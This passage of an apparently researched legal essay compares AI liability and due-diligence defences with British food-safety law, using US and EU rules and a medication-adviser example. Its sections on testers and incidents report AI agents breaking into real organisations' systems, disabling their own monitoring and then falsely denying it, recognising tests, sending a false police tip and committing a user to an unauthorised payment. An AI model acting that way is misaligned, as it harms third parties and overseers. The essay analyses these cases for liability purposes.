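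Colorado tried a broader duty in a 2024 act, which required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to decide on jobs or loans, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that met the act's detailed requirements, including documentation and, for deployers, impact assessments, would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The act also had a defence for a company that found and cured a violation while following NIST's risk framework or an equivalent.

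Like the Texas law, it left enforcement to the attorney general, so the presumption applied to penalties, not compensation. A company would have known in advance which steps would help its case, but a court could still have found that the company had not taken reasonable care. Under New South Wales food law, by contrast, a business satisfies the defence by proving that it followed an approved safety programme.

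No company ever used Colorado's presumption. After complaints from businesses, legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law. The new law drops both the general duty of care and the presumption, and has its own rule on how developers and deployers share fault.

### Protection against compensation claims

Some proposals would go much further than food law by protecting developers against claims by the people they harm. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models as safe. The developer of a certified model would have gained protection against claims for personal injury and property damage.

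The certificate would have carried far more weight than it does in a British court, where a test report did not protect the company that sold the dangerous toy tricycle. Under SB 813 the outcome would depend heavily on the quality of the certifier. If several bodies competed for developers' fees, a developer could choose the least demanding one, and the certifier would have the same conflict of interest as the melon farm's auditor. The state could reduce this risk by withdrawing approval from lax certifiers, but it would need to identify them before an accident happened.

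The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other "learned professionals" use in their work. A developer would be immune from civil claims over errors if it had published a model card, which describes how a model performs and where it fails, and a specification of how the model is meant to behave. It must also tell the professionals about known limitations and keep the documents up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the immunity. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would block state claims for such errors, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work.

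Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses tumours in a certain kind of scan, and the developer has disclosed this weakness. A doctor overlooks the warning, and a patient's cancer goes untreated. The patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, even if the developer could have fixed the fault cheaply. Careless design alone would not remove the developer's immunity.

Holding the user liable has some merit, because a doctor can examine the patient and order another scan, and liability gives the doctor a reason to read the maker's warnings. But the RISE Act reverses the order of responsibility in food law. The Food Safety Act demands most from the factory that made a pie and least from the corner shop that sold it in a sealed packet. The RISE Act would excuse an AI system's maker for publishing documents and leave the user to answer for the system's errors.

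A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would apply a similar idea to "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage. A developer of an advanced model would not be liable for such harm if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it.

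The figures are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, but the two bills would have opposite effects. If a model caused 150 deaths, the institute's bill would hold its developer liable even if the developer had taken every possible precaution. The Illinois bill would excuse a careless developer, provided it was not reckless and had published its reports. Publishing a report is a much weaker condition than due diligence. A developer could meet it by accurately describing a poor safety plan, while a food company that wrote down a poor cleaning plan would still lose in court.

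Supporters of such bills can argue that no company could pay for a disaster on that scale and that the threat of bankruptcy would discourage useful products. But a developer that cannot pay the full damages already escapes part of the cost. Excusing it from the rest would remove whatever incentive it still had to take care, unless the excuse required precautions that reduced the risk.

### "The AI did it" is no defence in California

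California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one excuse without creating a new kind of liability. If a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the hotel case, neither the developer nor the travel company could defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on the break-in by itself.

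The law still allows other defences, including that the defendant did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, and that somebody else was partly at fault. The hotel would still have to prove negligence or a defect under the ordinary rules. The developer could use its test records to show that it took reasonable care.

A developer barred from pleading that its agent acted on its own may still be able to make part of that argument by pleading that the harm was unforeseeable. It could say, for example, that nobody could have expected a booking agent to break into a hotel's computers. Californian courts will have to decide how far the two arguments differ. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes avoids this problem by also barring the defence that an AI model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

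## What could an AI developer show as reasonable precautions?

A developer could show a written safety plan, records proving that its staff followed it, enough testing for the number of people expected to use the model, and checks on the outside firms it relied on. Courts have hardly begun to judge AI developers' precautions, so the British cases on food, toys and pencils are a useful guide to what judges might ask for. The same evidence would matter whether the developer was proving its care to avoid a penalty or defending a negligence claim.

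| What courts asked of food and toy companies | AI counterpart | Evidence that would probably not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A system designed to prevent the offence | A safety framework | A framework that does not cover the harm that happened |
| Proof that staff follow the system | Logs, incident records and board minutes | A framework with no record of anyone applying it |
| Adequate sampling | Tests before release and monitoring afterwards | A small set of clean tests |
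| Checks on suppliers | Checks on outside testers and other contractors | A contract in which the supplier promises to be careful |

### A written system

A safety framework is a document that describes how a developer will manage risks as its models become more capable. For example, the developer may promise to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most of the industry's risk management is still voluntary.

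A court would first check whether the developer's safety framework covered the harm that occurred. The food defence requires care to avoid the particular offence, but most frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. A plan about biological weapons would not help a developer whose AI booking agent had wiped a hotel's records.

The court would then ask whether the framework had affected any decisions. Tesco's policies on out-of-date food were detailed, but its staff did not follow them. A developer could show that it delayed a release after a bad test result, or that its directors read the results and asked for more. A framework that has never changed a decision looks like Lord Reid's "paper scheme", although the reason may only be that no model has yet reached the danger level.

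Some of the evidence is in the product's design. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture (its safeguards) as a stand-in for the standard of care. If nothing in the booking agent's design limited which computers it could change, that would suggest carelessness, whatever the developer had promised in its documents. This method works better for precautions than for diligence, because a court can tell from the design that a system raises alarms but not whether anyone responded to them.

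### Benchmarks that a court could use now

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most detailed benchmark. Signatories that develop the most advanced models promise to write a safety framework, test their models, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, report serious incidents and keep records. They can rely on the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence. British judges took a similar view of the toy tricycle that met a published standard but was still dangerous.

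NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. A developer that followed it could prove that it had a process for managing risk, but would still have to justify the failure rate it had accepted.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new advanced model, and tell the state about certain critical incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation. Because a developer violates the law by breaking its own framework, it takes on more legal risk by promising more. A court applying a due diligence defence would avoid this problem by asking what a reasonable company would have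 promised.

The newest benchmark is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has four points on internal controls and independent audits but no enforcement mechanism. The phrase "morally binding" is President Trump's.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are meant to "ensure models do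 not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

The accord could matter in court even though nobody can enforce it. Once six companies have agreed to hire auditors and watch for models entering other people's systems, another developer of similar size would struggle to argue that either precaution was unreasonable. A signatory that missed the deadlines would have to explain why it had not done what it publicly called necessary. The board committee would also help show diligence at the top of the company, which is where British courts have looked for it since *Nattrass*.

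But the accord specifies little about quality. The companies write their own minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings to show a court a year later. The company being audited also pays the auditor, as the melon farm did before its deadly outbreak. A judge would want to know what the auditor examined and how the company responded to the criticisms.

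The US government has a framework for evaluating AI models, but Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government was keeping it private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. A court could hardly blame a small developer for failing tests it had never seen. The large companies that reviewed the framework with officials would have a weaker excuse for failing the tests.

### Why testing a model differs from testing a batch

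The toy importer's 18 tests proved little about the safety of its 80,000 toys. An AI developer can run far more tests, but people may use its model hundreds of millions of times. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 test prompts, meaning questions or instructions, and the model handles every one safely. If the model's true failure rate were 0.03%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

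At the usual 95% confidence level, the tests rule out only failure rates above 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would fail 30,000 times in 100 million uses.

| Tests with no failure | Failure rate that remains possible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

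A developer needs a separate target for each kind of harm and more tests for the worst kinds, because 30,000 wrong insulin doses would do far more damage than 30,000 bad restaurant tips.

Testing a model is often cheap, so a court might expect more of it. Unlike a toy, a model is not used up by testing. If running and marking each prompt cost one cent, 3 million tests would cost $30,000 and could reduce the possible failures in the example to 100. Judges who blamed a shop for not testing a "waterproof" watch in a glass of water would probably not excuse a large developer that stopped at 10,000 tests to save money. Tests of agents that work for hours on a task cost much more, so fewer would be reasonable.

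Marking an AI system's answers can be harder than collecting them. If the people or programs that mark them miss half of the failures, 10,000 tests with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above 0.06%, which would mean 60,000 failures in 100 million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. An importer can test a random sample of the toys it is about to sell, but before release a developer has no real uses to sample and must rely on guesses and records from older models. Suppose all 10,000 prompts are short questions in English, but 2% of real uses are long conversations in other languages, and the model fails in 5% of those. It will fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses, and testing more short English prompts will not reveal the problem.

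Unlike a toy, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer could try to make its tests more realistic and record how often the model appeared to recognise them. A court would have good reason to discount a clean result if the developer knew that the model had recognised most of the tests.

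Some users also look for failures deliberately. Random sampling estimates how often ordinary users will meet a fault, but if one prompt in ten million produces dangerous instructions, a determined person may find and share it. A developer therefore needs testers who attack the model. Their results do not give a simple failure rate, but the developer can show how skilled the testers were, how long they tried and whether it fixed the faults they found.

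Models are easier to check than toys in one respect, because every copy of a model is the same. A developer that finds a fault can often correct it for everyone who uses its servers, so monitoring after release is valuable, as it was for Golden Wonder's crisp machines. If a developer reviewed a random million of the 100 million real uses and found no failures, the failure rate would probably be below 0.0003%. The developer would not have to guess what real use looks like. Privacy rules may limit such reviews, and a developer cannot review uses of a downloaded open-weight model. An update could also introduce new faults, so old results are only partial evidence about the latest version.

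### Outside testers are suppliers too

British judges were unimpressed by companies that relied on a supplier's promise, and the same caution applies to firms that test AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

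The tests were supposed to be simulations with no internet connection, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. Neither company noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A court would probably agree, because checking a connection takes little effort compared with the damage a skilled hacking model can do. A company that directs such a model to attack a simulated target needs to know that the target is simulated.

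Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these incidents, because reading 10,000 of the 141,006 runs would have left Anthropic with about a 64% chance of missing all six runs involved. Its wider search also missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

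The original mistake would count against a due diligence defence. The later search would help show that the company took the problem seriously, and it could reduce a penalty, but it cannot make up for precautions that were missing at the time of the break-ins. A court might also ask why a company that could scan 481 million transcripts in September had not scanned its hacking tests in the spring.

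Government testers avoid the conflict of interest of a developer paying for its own audit. The US Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But official tests can go wrong. In 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. A developer that hands over a powerful model with its usual safeguards switched off would be wise to ask how the tester, even a government one, will contain it.

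### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and reaching data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

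In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but a court would still want to know whether a precaution or luck had limited the damage.

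The court would ask when each action took place and what instructions and technical limits applied at the time. By the end of July, Anthropic knew that its models could reach real systems during tests it believed were sealed off, so any similar action in August or September would look worse than one in June, just as out-of-date food looked worse in a Tesco store the council had already warned. The decision to cut web access in October would not count as an admission that the earlier rules were inadequate, because the High Court rejected that kind of reasoning in the Croydon knife case.

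### OpenAI's published cases and the Medicare portal

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A long list does not prove that a company is careless. A nearly empty book of refused sales counted against the Croydon shop, and a developer that recorded no incidents in millions of agent sessions would invite the same suspicion. The list would help OpenAI most if each entry recorded when staff found the problem, what they changed and whether the problem happened again.

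Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The coal company could blame its disobedient driver, but a court cannot convict an AI agent, so a judge would probably treat it more like one of the crisp factory's machines and ask how the developer made sure it kept working properly. A natural precaution would be to keep a record of the monitoring system that the agents could not alter.

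Whether a developer acted on warnings from its staff would also matter. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. If that is right, the emails raising those concerns would be strong evidence for a claimant or prosecutor. A class action over the break-in may give a Californian court an early chance to consider what OpenAI knew.

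The Medicare case raises the question of when a company must disclose a breach. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

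A delay of this kind would not by itself defeat a food-style defence, because the defence depends on the care taken to avoid the breach, and the delay came afterwards. The reason for the delay could still matter. If OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks, its monitoring may have been inadequate in June as well. If it noticed and waited, its precautions might have been sound, but a judge could consider the silence when setting a penalty. Food law also requires a business that has reason to believe it has sold unsafe food to withdraw it and tell the authorities immediately.

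The incidents Anthropic identified in July show why a court would need both dates. Three days after finding the break-ins, Anthropic told Irregular and the organisations it could reach, which is quick. But the earliest of the three dated from April, about three months before any warning. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything themselves.

Current benchmarks would cover only some of these delays. SB 53's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophe, so a breach of a health portal that hurt nobody would probably fall outside it. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but they report to European officials, not the Australian government.

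### An understated risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and such reports could be some of a developer's best evidence in court. In a practice version, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published this report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

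METR's review of the August 2026 report, published in November, found that Anthropic had understated how far AI was speeding up its research. METR had also studied internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

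Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the estimate of that acceleration affects which rules apply. On 10 November the company said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

A food factory would have a similar problem if its fridge thermometer read two degrees too low. The factory's temperature rule may be excellent, and the staff may follow it every day, but the chicken would still be too warm. A court would ask how often the factory checked the thermometer and what it did when an outsider reported the error. In Anthropic's case, the court would want the figures the company had in August, the names of those who chose the method, any objections from staff, and the date the company corrected its estimate.

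An understatement can be an honest mistake. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The British defence is stricter, because good faith does not help a company that failed to make a reasonable check. The main dispute would probably be whether Anthropic should have used METR's method itself in August.

The disagreement also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company gave METR access and METR was free to contradict it. An auditor who had only ever approved a company's reports would be a less convincing witness. But Anthropic had METR leave out of its public assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also redacts its risk reports, and says it asks the internal and external reviewers who see the full text whether the redactions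 are appropriate.

Commercial secrecy may justify keeping such evidence from competitors but not from a court or a prosecutor, as Walkers found with its factory records. A judge could protect Anthropic's secrets by reading the evidence in private.

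## Could fine-tuners and deployers rely on the developer's checks?

If AI law copied the food defence, fine-tuners and deployers could only partly rely on the developer's checks. A firm that fine-tunes a model resembles a factory that cooks an ingredient, and under the *Food Safety Act 1990* such a factory has to prove its own precautions. A deployer that offers the fine-tuned model unchanged resembles a shop, so it could rely on its supplier's checks. If it used the supplier's brand, it might not have to prove any checks.

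### A medication adviser that gives the wrong dose

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose open-weight model. A small software firm downloads it, fine-tunes it on medicine leaflets and pharmacists' answers, and supplies the result to a chain of 300 pharmacies as a medication adviser. In the first year, the chain offers the adviser on its website under the software firm's name. In the second year, the chain puts its own name on the adviser.

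A customer with arthritis asks how to take methotrexate, which patients with her condition take once a week. The adviser tells her to take her tablets every day. Daily doses can kill, and she spends a month in hospital.

Suppose also that Parliament has made it an offence to supply an AI adviser that gives dangerous medical advice, whatever the supplier intended, and has copied sections 20 and 21 of the Food Safety Act. The chain has committed the offence. A prosecutor could also charge the software firm or the developer if the chain's offence was due to that company's act or default.

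| Company | Food counterpart | Defences open to it | What it would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open-weight model | Miller | 21(1) | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence |
| Software firm that fine-tuned the model | Pie factory | 21(1) | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence |
| Pharmacy chain, first year (software firm's name) | Corner shop selling a factory's brand | 21(1), 21(3) or 21(4) | Under 21(4), that the offence was due to another company, and that it did not know of the danger and could not reasonably have been expected to know |
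| Pharmacy chain, second year (its own name) | Supermarket selling its own-label pie | 21(1) or 21(3) | Under 21(3), that the offence was due to another company, that it made reasonable checks or reasonably relied on its supplier's, and that it had no reason to suspect the danger |

The software firm has the hardest task. It made the adviser, so it cannot use the easier lists of conditions. It could show the court the developer's published test results, but they describe the model before the firm changed it. The firm would also have to prove that it took its own precautions, just as a pie factory that proved its flour was clean would still have to prove that it had cooked the meat.

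A court would expect the firm to have tested the finished adviser on drugs that patients take weekly, such as methotrexate, because confusing weekly and daily doses is a well-known mistake and the test takes almost no effort. The court might also ask why the firm had not added an ordinary computer program to check every dose against the official limit before the customer saw it. Omitting either precaution could defeat the defence.

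If the prosecutor charged the developer, the court would need to know which company's training had caused the mistake. The original model is still available, so an expert could ask both versions the customer's question a thousand times each. If the original always answered "once a week" and the adviser answered "every day" 40 times, the software firm's training probably introduced the fault. If both made the mistake equally often, the developer would have more to explain, although the software firm should still have noticed it.

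In the first year the pharmacy chain could try the defence in section 21(4), which requires no checks, but that defence suits a corner shop better than a business that employs hundreds of pharmacists. A court might well hold that the chain could reasonably have been expected to find out whether its adviser was right about a dangerous drug. Boots, also a pharmacy chain, lost its case over pencils because it had taken no samples, even though pencils were outside its main trade. Any earlier complaint about a wrong dose would weaken the chain's position.

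In the second year the chain could use section 21(3). Its supplier is the software firm, so the developer's tests would not count as the supplier's checks, though they might support the chain's case. The chain could read the firm's test results, ask which drugs they covered, and have its own pharmacists question the adviser and compare the results. Marking 3,000 answers at a minute each would take a pharmacist 50 hours. If every answer is right, the adviser's error rate on questions like those is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean 1,000 wrong answers in a million, so the pharmacists should concentrate on the drugs that do most harm.

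Changing the adviser's name does not change how safe it is. The distinction makes some sense in food law, because customers trust the name on the packet. But a patient who uses the adviser on a pharmacy's website probably trusts it because of the pharmacy, even if small print names a software firm. A legislator adapting the food rules might therefore give the easiest defence only to deployers whose customers would really think of the product as somebody else's.

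The rule on imports would also be awkward, because a shop that imports food loses the easier defences and many British businesses buy AI from abroad. If the software firm were in Boston, and using a model over the internet counted as importing it, the chain would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions even in the first year.

### If all three companies succeed

Suppose the developer tested its model thoroughly and warned against using it for medical advice without further tests. The software firm tested the adviser on 10,000 questions about doses, including those of weekly drugs, and added the program that checks doses. The chain examined these results and ran its own tests. But the customer misspelled the drug's name in an unusual way, and neither the adviser nor the checking program recognised it. If the court accepts that no reasonable precaution would have caught this,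 it would convict nobody.

The chain might have difficulty relying on section 21(3) or 21(4), because it would have to blame another company's "act or default" or information from another company. If the software firm had been as careful as it claimed, a court might doubt that there was any default. The court could still decide that training the adviser was an act that caused the offence, or that the chain had relied on the firm's test results.

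When everyone in a food chain proves diligence, the customer can still claim compensation from the producer, but the methotrexate patient might not be able to. If British courts decided that an AI adviser was not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, she would normally have to prove negligence against companies that had each just persuaded a court that they were careful. She would almost certainly lose and receive no compensation.

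She would do better in an EU country that had adopted the new product liability directive, if the adviser first went on sale there on or after 9 December 2026. She could claim from the software firm as the manufacturer. In the second year she could also claim from the chain, because it had presented the adviser as its own. Neither company could defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

If every company took all reasonable precautions, convicting one of them would do little to prevent the next accident. It is more worrying if each company checked its own part and nobody checked the whole. Suppose the software firm's adviser correctly wrote "take this once a week, never every day", but the chain's website cut long answers short, so the customer saw only the number of tablets. Neither the firm's tests nor the developer's would have shown a problem.

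Under section 21(1), a court could ask the chain why it had not tested the adviser on its own website. Under section 21(4), the chain would not have to prove that it had made any checks, unless shortening the answers counted as its own act or as "preparing" the adviser. A sealed pie is the same in the factory and in the shop, so excusing the shop from checks takes away little protection. An AI system may not be finished until the deployer connects it to a website, a database or a set of instructions, and the deployer may be the only company that sees the final version.

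### Where the comparison with food breaks down

A corner shop cannot test a sealed pie without spoiling it, but a pharmacy can test its AI adviser as often as it likes, so a deployer has less excuse here than a shop for making no checks. However, the deployer usually cannot see the other companies' training data or unpublished tests, and a small pharmacy may have nobody with time to mark 3,000 answers.

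The deployer's tests can also go out of date. If the software firm updates the adviser on Tuesday, Monday's tests describe the previous version. Even without an update, the facts the adviser relies on may change. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system's data becomes stale as scientists learn more, a problem known as concept drift. If regulators lowered the maximum dose of a drug in March, an adviser trained in January would still recommend the old maximum.

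The pharmacy would receive the official warning, but only the software firm could retrain the adviser. Kretschmer and colleagues note that collecting new data and retraining may cost a company more than it gains, even when society would benefit. They propose dividing liability between developers and deployers partly according to where the harm comes from. A food-style defence could work similarly if the precautions courts expected were for the pharmacy to pass on the warning and for the software firm to act on it. The pharmacy would also need to switch the adviser off, or stop it from discussing the drug, until the firm had corrected it.

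#### Uses the developer did not expect

A miller knows that people will eat the flour, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything that people will build with it. Under section 21(1), the developer would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions to avoid an offence that another company committed with a product the developer had never seen. Many people ask chatbots about their health, so the developer could test how its own model answered medical questions, but it could hardly test every medication adviser that others might build.

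*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the same problem with agents, where the user may not have chosen the harmful step and the developer may not have foreseen it. One man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

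Some scholars think it is enough that developers can foresee this general kind of failure. Yao accepts that foreseeability may help to establish a duty of care, but doesn't think it settles how to divide fault between several parties. Yao would have courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

The pharmacy's logs would show what the customer asked, what the adviser answered and whether the adviser should have asked another question first, but not whether the developer's training or the software firm's caused the mistake. A court would also need a copy of each version of the model, so keeping them is a sensible precaution for any firm that expects to blame its supplier.

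#### Safeguards that fine-tuning weakens

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken the developer's safeguards, because it changes the parameters they depend on. Suppose the original model usually told people who asked about doses to check with a pharmacist. The software firm then trains it on 20,000 short, confident answers, because customers dislike long ones. The model may learn to give short, confident answers in general, and drop its warnings even about drugs that the firm's examples never mentioned.

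The software firm therefore cannot assume that the original model's safety results still hold. It would need to repeat the developer's safety tests on the adviser and run its own tests on doses. Repeating the developer's tests would be easy if the developer published them but difficult otherwise. A developer could help fine-tuners be careful, and strengthen its own defence, by releasing the tests with the model.

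#### Contracts that move the cost

Companies also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. Open-weight licences usually supply the model "as is", which means the developer promises nothing about its quality. Business contracts may require the customer to cover the supplier's losses if somebody sues (an indemnity).

Companies cannot settle by contract who has committed an offence, so under a food-style law each would still need its own defence. But they can agree an indemnity that determines who ultimately pays the damages. Suppose the patient wins £200,000 from the software firm, and the firm's contract makes the pharmacy chain repay it. The firm then loses nothing, even though it made the adviser and could have fixed it most easily. If the chain is more powerful, the contract may instead make the small software firm pay, and the firm may go bankrupt before it has paid the damages.

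Schnurr, a research fellow at CERRE, a Brussels think tank, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk. He suggests that the EU's AI Office could write voluntary model contract terms to help companies divide responsibility this way. Voluntary terms would be most useful between companies of similar size, since a developer with thousands of small customers has little reason to accept a contract that costs it more.

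### How current rules treat firms that modify a model

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", broadly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* reproduces the rule on when another company takes over those duties for a high-risk system. A company does so if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

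An adviser on drug doses would probably be high-risk if EU regulators classed it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The software firm would then be the provider in the first year, and the chain would take over that role when it put its own name on the adviser. This is harsher than food law, where a supermarket that sells under its own label loses one easy defence but can still rely on its supplier's checks. But Article 25 leaves room for the two companies to allocate the duties differently by contract, whereas a supermarket cannot use a contract to remove its liability to prosecution.

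These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, delays the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the delay gives time to prepare technical standards. In June the Commission was still writing its guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

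#### The one-third threshold

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the open-weight model in the example. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with when a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

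The software firm would be nowhere near this threshold. Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the firm trained it on 10 million tokens three times over. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computing, so the firm's share is

30 million ÷ 15 trillion = 0.0002%

To pass one-third, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, about 170,000 times as many. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a firm that cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took to train can use a third of a standard figure instead. That figure is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the most powerful category, and 10²³ for others.

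The threshold is only a rule of thumb. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the change is dangerous. A short training run can remove an important warning, just as a teaspoon of peanut flour can make a large nut-free cake deadly for someone with an allergy. But the computing threshold determines only who owes the duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The software firm would still be responsible for the adviser as the provider of an AI system, and would have many more duties if the adviser were high-risk.

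A lack of information about the model may be a more serious problem for the software firm. Developers must normally give companies that build on their general-purpose models documentation covering the model's intended tasks and technical requirements, among other things. The AI Act exempts developers of genuinely free and open-source models from this duty if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information and the model does not have systemic risk. The software firm might find little in that published information about how the model handles medical questions.

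#### Colorado's rule on sharing fault

Colorado decides who counts as a developer mainly by looking at the system's purpose. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers AI that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and access to health care. A firm that deliberately changes a system's intended use so that it influences these decisions becomes a developer. The original developer stops being one if an unaffiliated firm changes the system's intended use. This test would fit the medication adviser better than the EU's threshold, because the software firm changed what the model was for but used very little computing.

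The law does not cover the methotrexate patient, whose claim does not involve such a decision. Its rule on sharing fault applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination. Suppose the pharmacy chain also buys a tool from the software firm to rank job applicants, and the tool marks down older people. A rejected applicant wins $100,000 for age discrimination. If the court finds the software firm 70% at fault and the chain 30%, the firm's share is $70,000 and the chain's is $30,000.

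If the software firm has gone bankrupt, the applicant may get only $30,000. The new law does not make either company pay the other's share, though it leaves in place any older rule that does. An applicant could therefore lose most of the award because the chain chose a financially weak supplier, even though the applicant had no say in that choice.

The law voids any indemnity that would protect a company from paying for its own part in the discrimination, though companies can still buy insurance. But a developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. A developer can therefore reduce its exposure by describing the permitted uses narrowly. That is reasonable if it expects customers to obey, but much less reasonable if its salespeople encourage the forbidden uses.

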